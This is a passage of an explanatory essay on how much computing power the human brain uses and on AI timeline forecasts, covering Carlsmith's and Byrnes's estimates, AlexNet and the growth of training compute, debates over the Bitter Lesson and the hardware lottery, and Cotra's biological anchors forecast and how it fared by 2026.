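The limit method uses a result named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3×10⁻²¹ joules of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

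20 ÷ (3×10⁻²¹) ≈ 7×10²¹ bits per second.

If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace each step, no more than 7×10²¹ FLOPS is necessary. Neither condition is certain. For example, a computer can in theory calculate without erasing anything. Carlsmith was more struck by how inefficient the brain is by this measure, since one nerve impulse in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

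Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. His central figure lies between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶, so the middle of the range had hardly changed after two decades of neuroscience. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most published estimates multiply synapses by signals in much the same way. Carlsmith points out that if this approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

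### How much does a single neuron compute?

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from work on individual neurons. A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites, which can combine them in complicated ways before anything reaches the cell body. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict when a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron would fire. They needed a network seven layers deep, but a small network with a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation.

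By Carlsmith's calculation, the deep network uses about 2×10¹⁰ FLOPS. If every neuron needs one, the brain needs

2×10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ neurons = 2×10²¹ FLOPS,

or about two million H100s, at nearly $5 million an hour. Hardware would then be nowhere near human level at a human price.

Carlsmith did not give this result much weight. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network could probably make the same predictions, and they were predicting the timing of impulses to the millisecond, a precision the brain may not need. Predicting a system can also take far more computing than the system does. Forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't perform all the computations a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to teach a real neuron a task that normally takes a large network, such as recognizing handwritten digits. If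 the neuron succeeded, the high estimates would become much more credible.

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, suggested that dendrites might add little to the computation needed to model a neuron, because their tree-like branching limits how many ways they can combine signals. In Carlsmith's illustration, a simple neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 operations. Giving it ten branches that each process 100 inputs separately raises this only to 1,120. The argument is weaker if the branches need constant updating even when few signals arrive, because the computation needed could then rise a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model a neuron's firing.

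### Memory, bandwidth and a gaming PC

All these estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and can reach it quickly. Carlsmith made that assumption deliberately, and he warned readers not to conclude from his figures that any particular machine could do the brain's work. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses stores 5 bits, the brain holds

10¹⁴ × 5 = 5×10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. One chip may be fast enough to match a brain, but storing a brain would take nearly 800 chips, at about $1,800 an hour. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, storing it would take nearly 8,000. By this test, hardware in 2026 is still far too expensive, unless many copies of a program can share the same stored knowledge. Language model providers already save money this way by serving many users from one stored model.

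Access to memory may be a bigger problem than its size. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes Jacob Cannell, who estimated that graphics chips of about 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from memory. Cannell wrote that the two rates were nearly equal for much of the history of computing. The brain has no such gap, because its synapses both store and process information. The gap in newer chips also makes the 2026 recalculation of AI Impacts' formula look too favourable, because its brain estimate relies on the ratio of communication to arithmetic in older computers.

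Byrnes nevertheless gave a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run human-level AI at human speed. The program had to be as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, but after learning how to build such a program, developers would have about three years to make it efficient.

He started from Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate, but thought the brain was more likely to have 10¹⁴ synapses than 10¹⁵ and that one operation per signal was enough. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOPS. He then argued that programmers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a chip, without imitating neurons, and might reduce the computation by another factor of 100, though he offered no calculation for that factor. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. A perfectly faithful imitation of the Super Nintendo,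 a 1990 console that ran at about 3 megahertz, struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, whereas rougher imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The example supports his general point, but doesn't show how large the saving would be for a brain. It also shows why the 10¹⁹ FLOPS that Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 for emulating a human brain doesn't contradict Carlsmith's functional figure.

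On memory, Byrnes argued that the number of synapses is a poor guide to how much a person knows. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, equivalent to learning 100 bits a second for 25 years. That rate is fifty times the one behind Minsky's estimate, but the total is still thousands of times less than the synapse count suggests. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to go through all 10 gigabytes a hundred times each second.

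Cannell objected that a program that compresses its memory has to do more calculation to use it. Byrnes replied that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, seemed to use about ten times less computing per "thought" than the matching part of the cortex, so the brain's bulky storage didn't appear to reduce the computing it needed. That comparison depends on what counts as a thought, and Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after the criticism. In June 2024 he also raised his limit on human memory to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized 9,000 books or more. He kept his headline estimate, but 100 gigabytes would no longer fit in the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory, so the PC would have to fetch much of it from slower memory.

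Some people went much lower than Byrnes. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level intelligence for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. This is almost exactly McCarthy's old position, and Moravec's old objection also applies, since a 286 is too slow to process live video. Others went higher. On the prediction site Metaculus, 108 forecasters gave a median of 3×10¹⁷ FLOPS for an AI that matches people, five years after the first demonstration of one. Byrnes suspected that many of them were assuming no important new algorithms. If his own estimate failed, he thought it would most likely be for a similar reason, that researchers had missed some principle the brain uses and made up for it with far more hardware.

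### From running a program to creating one

These works make it plausible that by 2020 a computer no more expensive than a person had the arithmetic speed to run a human-level program. Carlsmith priced a V100 at about $10,000, so ten of them, enough for 10¹⁵ FLOPS, cost about $100,000, well below AI Impacts' limit of $2.6 million. The case is weaker for memory, and it fails if a single neuron does as much computation as one of Beniaguev's networks.

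None of this shows that anyone could have created the program, and Carlsmith wrote that AI as capable as the brain might not arrive soon even if his best guesses were right. Drexler thought training, at least, need not take long. He calculated that a petaflop machine could train the image and speech systems in hours and the translation system in weeks, and noted that one training run could serve any number of copies. But each of those systems did one narrow job. The translation system took about 10²¹ FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took 500,000 times more.

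People seem to need much less computing to learn than AI does. Byrnes points out that raising a 20-year-old engineer takes only about twenty times as much brain computing as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that training an AI takes several hundred million times as much computing as running it for a year. Byrnes had no good explanation for the difference, except that brains and language models learn in different ways.

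If developers knew how to make a machine learn as a child does, the hardware to train it once would be cheap. Renting one H100 for twenty years would cost about $410,000 at March 2026 prices, and a thousand chips could finish in about a week if the work could be divided among them. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the starting design by trial and error. A hundred full attempts would cost $41 million, which a large AI company could easily afford, but a million would cost $410 billion. Estimates of the brain's speed don't show how many attempts developers would need.

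## Deep learning and the evidence that hardware had been the obstacle

From 2012 on, neural networks with many layers, known as deep learning, overtook rival methods in recognizing images, transcribing speech and playing Go. Their main training method, backpropagation, dated from the 1980s or earlier, and most machine learning researchers had given up on it by the late 1990s. Its revival, on machines that could train networks much faster, counts against the view that AI lacked only ideas. But each of these systems did a narrow job, so their success doesn't show how much computing it would take to train human-level AI.

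### AlexNet

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers for a set of examples. Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, had worked on small problems for years. According to Communications of the ACM, they could succeed on weak computers because they processed a window of perhaps 100 pixels instead of millions.

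Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, the much larger network of this kind that won the 2012 contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from 1.2 million labelled examples. With five guesses per picture, the AlexNet team's entry failed on 15.3 percent of pictures and the runner-up on 26.2 percent. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a collection of 15 million pictures. A single network trained without the extra pictures failed on 18.2 percent, which would still have won easily.

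Training one network took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. The network was too big for one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team split it across both. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that its size was limited mainly by memory and by how long they were willing to spend on training, and that they could probably improve the results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Moravec had said much the same about robot vision in 1976.

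OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) later estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. One counts the operations in the network:

1.2 million pictures × 90 passes × 0.75×10⁹ multiply-and-add steps × 2 operations × 3 ≈ 4.9×10¹⁷ FLOP.

The factor of 3 is there because training works backwards through the network as well as forwards. The other method starts from the chips and assumes that they did useful work at a third of their peak speed:

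2 chips × 1.58×10¹² FLOPS × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5×10¹⁷ FLOP.

Labelling one picture with AlexNet takes about 1.5×10⁹ operations. At one operation per instruction, a 1-MIPS computer would need 25 minutes, provided it could store the network's 60 million weights. McCarthy's claim that old computers were fast enough is therefore nearly true of running AlexNet, if a 25-minute wait is acceptable. But nobody could write such a program by hand, and training the network, the known way of producing it by machine, would take the same computer about 15,000 years.

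### Hinton's explanation of the long delay

Geoffrey Hinton, the senior member of the AlexNet team, had worked on backpropagation since the 1980s. In lecture slides he argued that researchers, himself included, had wrongly concluded from its early failures that it couldn't make good use of many layers. His list of the real reasons for those failures is best known from his 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*. An earlier version appears in the slides for *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a 2012 course by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues.

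| | 2012 version, about the 1990s | 2015 version, about 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Thousands of times too slow | Millions of times too slow |
| Labelled datasets | Hundreds of times too small | Thousands of times too small |
| Starting weights | Not sensible | "Stupid" |
| Other faults | Networks too small | Wrong type of non-linearity |

The two figures for computers differ because they refer to different periods. AlexNet's two cards did about 10¹² useful operations a second. That is a million times the 1 MIPS of a typical AI program in 1986, and two thousand times the 500 MIPS that Moravec gives for 1998. Hinton showed no calculation on either slide, but if AlexNet is the standard, both figures are about right.

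They are right only for ordinary computers, however. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, ran backpropagation on the GF11, an experimental IBM machine with 566 processors, at 900 million connections a second. Training AlexNet means processing about 8×10¹⁶ connections, so at that rate, and with enough memory, the GF11 would have needed nearly three years, which is very long for an experiment but not impossible. The photographs would have been harder to get. ImageNet's creators gathered the photographs AlexNet learned from on the web, which did not exist in 1989, and paid people online to label them. Data was therefore a separate obstacle, which people arguing about hardware and software had mostly overlooked.

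The last two rows of the table are mostly about software. If the starting weights are badly chosen, the error signal can fade away or blow up as it passes back through the layers, and the network hardly learns. The non-linearity, or activation function, is the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. Older networks used smooth curves that flatten out at both ends. AlexNet used

output = max(0, input),

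so a unit passes on a positive total unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. In a test on a smaller network, Krizhevsky and colleagues reached the same training error six times faster with this rule than with one of the older curves. If the saving was as large for AlexNet, the old curve would have stretched five and a half days of training to about a month. The team thought they could not have experimented with such large networks without the change.

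*Moore's Law and AGI Timelines*, a 2017 blog post, assessed which items on Hinton's 2015 list favour hardware. It counted slow computers as clear evidence that progress depends on hardware and bad starting weights as mild evidence for the importance of ideas, and drew no conclusion from the small datasets. It counted the activation function as weak evidence for hardware, arguing that researchers had avoided the better function for theoretical reasons and that faster machines let them find such things by trial and error. This seems to overstate the case for hardware, since the new function takes one line of code and reduced the amount of hardware the team needed.

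A better argument for hardware is that backpropagation, the older method, turned out to be sufficient once there was enough data and computing. Before AlexNet, Hinton and others had revived interest in deep networks with pre-training, in which the network first learned one layer at a time from unlabelled data and backpropagation then made the final adjustments. In 2009 this produced a speech system with an error rate of 23.0 percent on a standard test, against a previous best of 24.4 percent, and pre-training seemed to be the missing insight. Krizhevsky and colleagues left it out of AlexNet to keep their experiments simple, although they expected that it would have helped. By 2015 Hinton's slides described pre-training as unnecessary for getting backpropagation to work, and useful mainly when labelled examples are scarce.

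### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's 2018 analysis centred on a chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, that plots the compute used to train well-known AI systems. OpenAI estimated each figure by one or both of the methods above, aiming to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. When OpenAI extended the data back to 1959, it found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

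Most of the growth after 2012 came from using more chips at once, which OpenAI points out required new techniques as well as money. Until 2014 most projects used between one and eight graphics chips because few people had the software to train on more. Between 2014 and 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, but adding more brought diminishing returns. New techniques then made larger numbers of chips useful, for instance by letting a network process far more examples before each adjustment of its weights.

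This complicates the claim that hardware had been the obstacle to AI. In 2012 somebody with enough money could already have bought hundreds of graphics chips, but researchers lacked a way to use that many on one network and a reason to think it would be worth the money. AlexNet gave them a reason, and programmers gradually developed ways to do it.

The chart also measures the compute that went into the systems, not how capable they were, and OpenAI chose systems known for using a lot of compute. OpenAI did report that in many fields more compute seemed to improve performance predictably and often complemented better algorithms. The growth in compute has since slowed but not stopped. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models had doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. The largest run it lists used about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet.

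### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that the methods that win in the end are general ones that can use more and more computation. It names two, search and learning. Sutton thought researchers keep choosing other methods because a project lasts only a few years, and the available computing hardly changes in that time. The quickest way to improve a program is then to build in what people know about the problem. But the extra knowledge makes the program complicated and less able to benefit from faster machines, and a simpler method eventually overtakes it.

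Sutton supported this with four histories. In chess, Deep Blue's victory by massive search dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go programmers spent years using human knowledge to avoid search, but twenty years after Deep Blue, programs that combined large-scale search with learning from self-play did better. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. In vision, researchers had designed programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but deep networks that learned what to look for did much better.

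Go is an especially good test because McCarthy had said the programs played badly because they didn't analyse positions the way humans do. Programs went on to beat the best players without anyone having to write that kind of analysis into them. His defenders could reply that a network trained to learn which moves are worth considering may have found something like it by itself.

Sutton chose cases in which the general method won and left out general methods that got more computing and still disappointed, so his essay can't show how often the rule fails. He also doesn't say that hardware is enough. In his account of speech recognition, the computing became available "and a means [software] was found to put it to good use".

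Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that deep learning still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. His first example was convolution. An object can appear anywhere in a picture, and people built this fact into the network's design. A network that had to learn it would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the number and arrangement of the layers, decide how training will proceed, and label the examples. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to ignore all this work.

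The AlexNet paper supports Brooks on convolution. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task, so the network needed a lot of prior knowledge to make up for the missing data. They chose a convolutional design because its assumptions about images are strong and mostly correct, and because it has far fewer connections to train. Sutton doesn't deny this, since he lists convolution among the few notions that modern vision systems keep. He and Brooks disagree about whether a handful of very general assumptions counts as building in knowledge. Even if it does, it is far less knowledge than the vision programs of the 1990s contained.

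Brooks also thought that the lack of some of this knowledge did harm. A network for self-driving cars had classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they can judge an object's real colour under different lighting, which the network could not do. A person may also learn from a handful of examples what a network needs millions to learn, so Brooks concluded that an important idea was still missing. McCarthy had said something similar about chess programs.

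Brooks's point about labels has weakened with time because language models learn mostly from ordinary text, which people wrote for other purposes. He also called the growing cost of training unsustainable because only very large companies could afford it, and he expected the slowing of Moore's law to make the problem worse. Developers have so far kept paying, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has continued to rise.

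### The hardware lottery

Chips do some kinds of calculation much better than others, though Sutton wrote about computation as if it were a single resource that keeps getting cheaper. These differences can decide which research looks promising. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival is just as good or better.

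Her main example is the long neglect of neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and deep convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time were poorly suited to them. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and a machine can do many of those calculations at the same time. An ordinary processor works through its instructions largely in sequence and fetches data from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and films, do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

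Hooker also describes a lottery in programming languages. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, which suited the rule-based, logical AI that McCarthy preferred but made neural networks awkward to write.

It is less clear whether the early parallel computers failed because of their design or their speed. Hooker thinks that machines like the Connection Machine of 1985 were well suited to logic programming but poorly suited to neural networks. The machine's designer, Daniel Hillis, recalls in an interview for Web of Stories that people did use it for neural networks and that the basic architecture was sound, but that it was "thousands of times too slow". If he is right, lack of speed explains more of the delay, and the hardware lottery less, than Hooker suggests.

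Hooker's argument also applies to deep learning itself. Capsule networks, a design from 2017, were meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and other AI chips, so a researcher who tests both designs on the usual hardware will prefer the convolutional network. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten convolutional networks on chips that suited them, and Hooker admits that such questions are hard to answer. Finding out is expensive, since she estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

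So the success of deep learning does not prove that it is the most efficient route to intelligence. A method that needs far less computing could exist but perform poorly on every machine researchers own. In *The hardware is the software*, Lavdevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) combine Hooker's point with Sutton's, arguing that the best algorithms have tended to be those that best exploit the hardware of their day. One example is Deep Blue, whose method suited digital circuits and had little in common with a brain.

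### From enough hardware to algorithms that can use more

The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is the strongest evidence for the importance of software in this period. Its inventors did not need the largest machines of 2017 to show that it worked, and OpenAI lists it among important results that took only modest compute. Training it used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 15 times as much as AlexNet. OpenAI estimates that a production translation system of the time used 79 petaflop/s-days, nearly 900 times as much as the transformer.

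But much of the transformer's value came later, from bigger machines, because its advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. One reason is that it can process all the words of a training text in parallel, which suits graphics chips. A laboratory limited to the computers of 1990 would have had little use for it. McCarthy had said AI needed new ideas, and Moravec had said it needed more computation. The transformer was a new idea that was useful because it let developers use more computation.

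This changed what it means to ask whether hardware is sufficient. The early debate was about a finished program that nobody had written, which would need some fixed amount of computing power. A system that learns can improve with longer training and a larger network, so no fixed amount is enough in general. AlexNet's two graphics cards were enough for a 15 percent error rate on one set of photographs. The useful questions are how quickly a method improves with more compute and data, and at what point it stops improving. Algorithms differ greatly in this, so the choice of software also determines how much a system gains from more hardware.

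People who had seen this happen still thought ideas mattered. Hinton told MIT Technology Review, in *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), that AI would need "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" as well as a massive increase in scale, and by 2025 his AlexNet co-author Ilya Sutskever was again emphasizing research ideas. Forecasters, though, saw a way to make estimates without a theory of intelligence. They could assume that some trainable method would eventually reach human level, estimate how much compute its training would take, and work out when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

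## Cotra's 2020 forecast of training compute and how it fared

The best-known forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated when a computer would be fast enough to run a human-level program. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train one, and then when somebody could afford that much. She tied the compute estimate to a fixed state of software by asking how much would be enough for researchers who had the methods of 2020 and two to five years to work out a design.

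Cotra defined transformative AI ("TAI") as AI that would raise the economy's growth rate about tenfold, from 3 percent a year to 30 percent. This standard differs from doing virtually all the cognitive work a person can do, though she thought a single system with that effect would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do.

### From running a brain to training one

Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOPS, Carlsmith's central figure, as the speed of the brain. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much to run, because artificial networks still seemed somewhat less efficient than brains. To get from running compute to training compute, she used the formula

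training compute = F × H × N.

F is the number of operations the model does per second of its experience, and N is the number of examples it has to learn from. H is the horizon length, the seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model is an improvement. From existing networks, Cotra estimated that N grows with the number of parameters P roughly as 1,700 × P^0.8. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOPS would have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, which makes N about 6.5×10¹⁴. If the horizon is one year,

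10¹⁶ × 3×10⁷ × 6.5×10¹⁴ ≈ 2×10³⁸ FLOP.

This is close to the median of 10³⁸ that she got by using ranges of values instead of single numbers.

The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but somebody choosing a research project may have to wait a year for it. She suspected that animals had evolved their ability to learn quickly through selection over generations of months or years, so training a network to learn as well might require feedback on the same timescale. But there may be shortcuts, such as having human judges reward sensible steps towards a distant goal. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. It still beat people, because it was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy hardly mattered.

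Cotra compared six "anchors", each a guess at the compute needed for training based on a different fact about biology. The last column below shows how long the training run would take on one machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOPS, her estimate of the brain's speed.

| Anchor | Basis | Median (FLOP) | Probability | Years on one brain-speed machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes by age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% | 300,000 |
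| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% | 300 million |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3×10³³ | 10% | 100 billion |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3×10³⁴ | 30% | 1 trillion |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% | 3×10¹⁵ |
| Evolution | All the computing in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 3×10¹⁸ |

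She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

So a computer can be as fast as a brain and still be far too slow for training. Finishing even the short-horizon run in a hundred days would take more than a billion such computers.

The lifetime anchor starts from a much smaller number. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPS for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because AI seemed to learn inefficiently. OpenAI's GPT-3 had trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and still couldn't do most jobs that depend on language. She then raised the median to 10²⁸ because companies could already afford smaller runs, and would presumably have paid for one if it could produce transformative AI. Grace had drawn a similar conclusion in 2015 from the absence of a robot revolution.

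For evolution, Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She admitted that she had spent little time on this figure, but she gave it only a 10 percent probability and used it mostly as a generous upper limit.

Cotra turned these requirements into dates by extending trends in computing prices, spending on the largest training runs, and algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

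### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, replied with a long invented dialogue in which he argues with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy. He thought that no biological quantity could tell forecasters when AI would arrive, and that each forecaster had repeated the last one's mistake by choosing a different one. In 1988 Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a brain and expected human-level AI around 2010. In about 2006 somebody on the internet instead added up the computing done by evolution, got around 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AI was very far off. Cotra then used the computing needed to train a brain-sized network.

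His reason was that the date depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but nobody knows how to plot the other two. More knowledge should reduce the hardware needed, and AI arrives when the rising supply of hardware meets that falling requirement. A forecaster who can plot only the supply can't say when that will be. He compared brain-based forecasts to noting that the brain uses 20 watts and expecting AI as soon as somebody can supply a computer with 20 watts.

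Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought this misrepresented how methods change. At that rate, AI methods improved only about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so somebody with the knowledge of 2006 and fifty times the computing power should have been able to reproduce anything AI did in 2021. He found this absurd, since in 2006 researchers could barely train a network with more than a few layers and had no standard way to turn much more computing into much better results. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, which supports Yudkowsky because no single yearly rate can describe that kind of improvement.

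Yudkowsky also pointed out that people have tended to predict AI about thirty years ahead, whatever the year, and that Cotra's forecast did the same. This is a reason to be suspicious of her forecast, but it doesn't identify an error in her calculation.

Yudkowsky found it harder to answer whether Cotra's figures at least set an upper limit. If a known kind of training run would work at huge scale, better ideas could only make AI arrive sooner. He doubted that it would work, suspecting that a GPT-style network scaled up to brain size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. But then the true requirement could be higher than Cotra's estimate, and he couldn't also say that her estimate was predictably too high. He conceded that there was "some justice" in this objection. He then separated his two claims, holding that the method gave very little information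 about dates and that, on his own quite different view, her dates were too late.

Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how developers would build transformative AI. He defended a more modest use of her work in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog, Cold Takes. According to *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, also on Cold Takes, Cotra had run a conservative version in which hardware efficiency took 3.5 years to double and could never improve more than 10,000-fold, and it still gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. This shows that slower hardware progress alone would not push the median date past 2100, but it doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's doubt about whether the training run would work.

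### Why the date was probably twenty years too late

In 2026 Scott Alexander revisited the forecast with five years of data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had compared a later version of the model with figures from Epoch AI. Tom Davidson had built that version for Open Philanthropy to forecast how fast AI would go from partial to full automation of cognitive work. He allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

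Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Their main mistake was to estimate algorithmic progress at 30 percent a year, when it turned out to be about 200 percent. They also made a smaller error by leaving out the growing length of training runs. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Alexander says they expected. With corrected inputs, Crox's version of the model gives a date of 2030.

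A rough calculation shows why the growth rate matters so much. Cotra's median falls within the medium-horizon anchor, at about 3×10³⁴ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 10²³, so effective compute had to grow by a factor of 3×10¹¹, and

years needed = log(3×10¹¹) ÷ log(growth per year).

| Growth in effective compute | Years from 2020 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold a year | 32 | 2052 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 21 | 2041 |
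| 5.3-fold a year | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 11 | 2031 |

The last row agrees with Crox. The second row does not match Cotra's forecast, whose median requires average growth of only about 2.3-fold. She may have expected growth to slow later, or Alexander may have copied the wrong number, because 3.6 also appears in his explanation as the actual yearly growth in compute before counting better algorithms. Either way, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, would raise average growth from 2.3-fold to 5.3-fold and bring the date forward by sixteen years.

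Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She started from the sixteen-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured for AlexNet, then assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad ability nobody has yet achieved. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed at the time that she had based the figure on one paper about image classifiers, though his main complaint was about her reliance on Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, also expected faster algorithmic progress, and criticized her for using single values instead of ranges, which might have shown that this input was the one to worry about.

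Alexander explains the error by saying that AlexNet's task had become easy and most of the simple improvements had already been made, whereas the most advanced AI still has plenty of room for them. Another possible explanation is that Cotra's model multiplies hardware and algorithms as if they were separate, although Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the gains from better algorithms appear only at large scale.

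Her critics' predictions have a mixed record. Developers still train large neural networks by gradually adjusting their weights, and Alexander thinks nothing since 2020 has been the kind of new method Yudkowsky predicted. The nearest candidate came around 2024, when models began to do much more computing while answering a question. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050 either because existing methods succeeded early or because somebody found better ones, and the first now looks likely. His guess that scaled-up GPT models would stall at about GPT-4's level looks wrong, although nobody has tested it in its original form because developers have since added so much other training.

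### The largest training runs against the anchors

The largest training run on Epoch AI's list, Grok 4's, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. That is 500 times Cotra's estimate of the computation a brain does by age 32, so by the standard of human learning, AI was short of good enough software rather than hardware.

Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to count the improvement in algorithms. At threefold a year for five years, Grok 4's run was worth

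5×10²⁶ × 3⁵ ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

in 2020 terms. That is about twelve times the adjusted lifetime anchor, 80 times less than the short-horizon anchor and 250,000 times less than the medium one. With Cotra's own rate of 1.3-fold a year, the same run would be worth only 2×10²⁷ and would not yet have reached the lowest anchor.

Alexander treats the short-horizon anchor as already ruled out, because AI can do most tasks that take a person seconds and had progressed to tasks that take hours, approaching a day. This seems premature, because Cotra's horizon is the time before a model gets useful feedback in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. She also allowed that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. And if these conversions are right, nobody had yet done the training run that the anchor describes.

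Enough hardware now exists to reach the short-horizon anchor, which six years of algorithmic progress have reduced from 10³¹ to about 1.4×10²⁸ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Running at a third of their peak speed, those chips could perform that much computation in about eight months. Reaching the medium-horizon anchor would still take them about two thousand years with 2026 methods.

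### Sutskever: big computers and too few ideas

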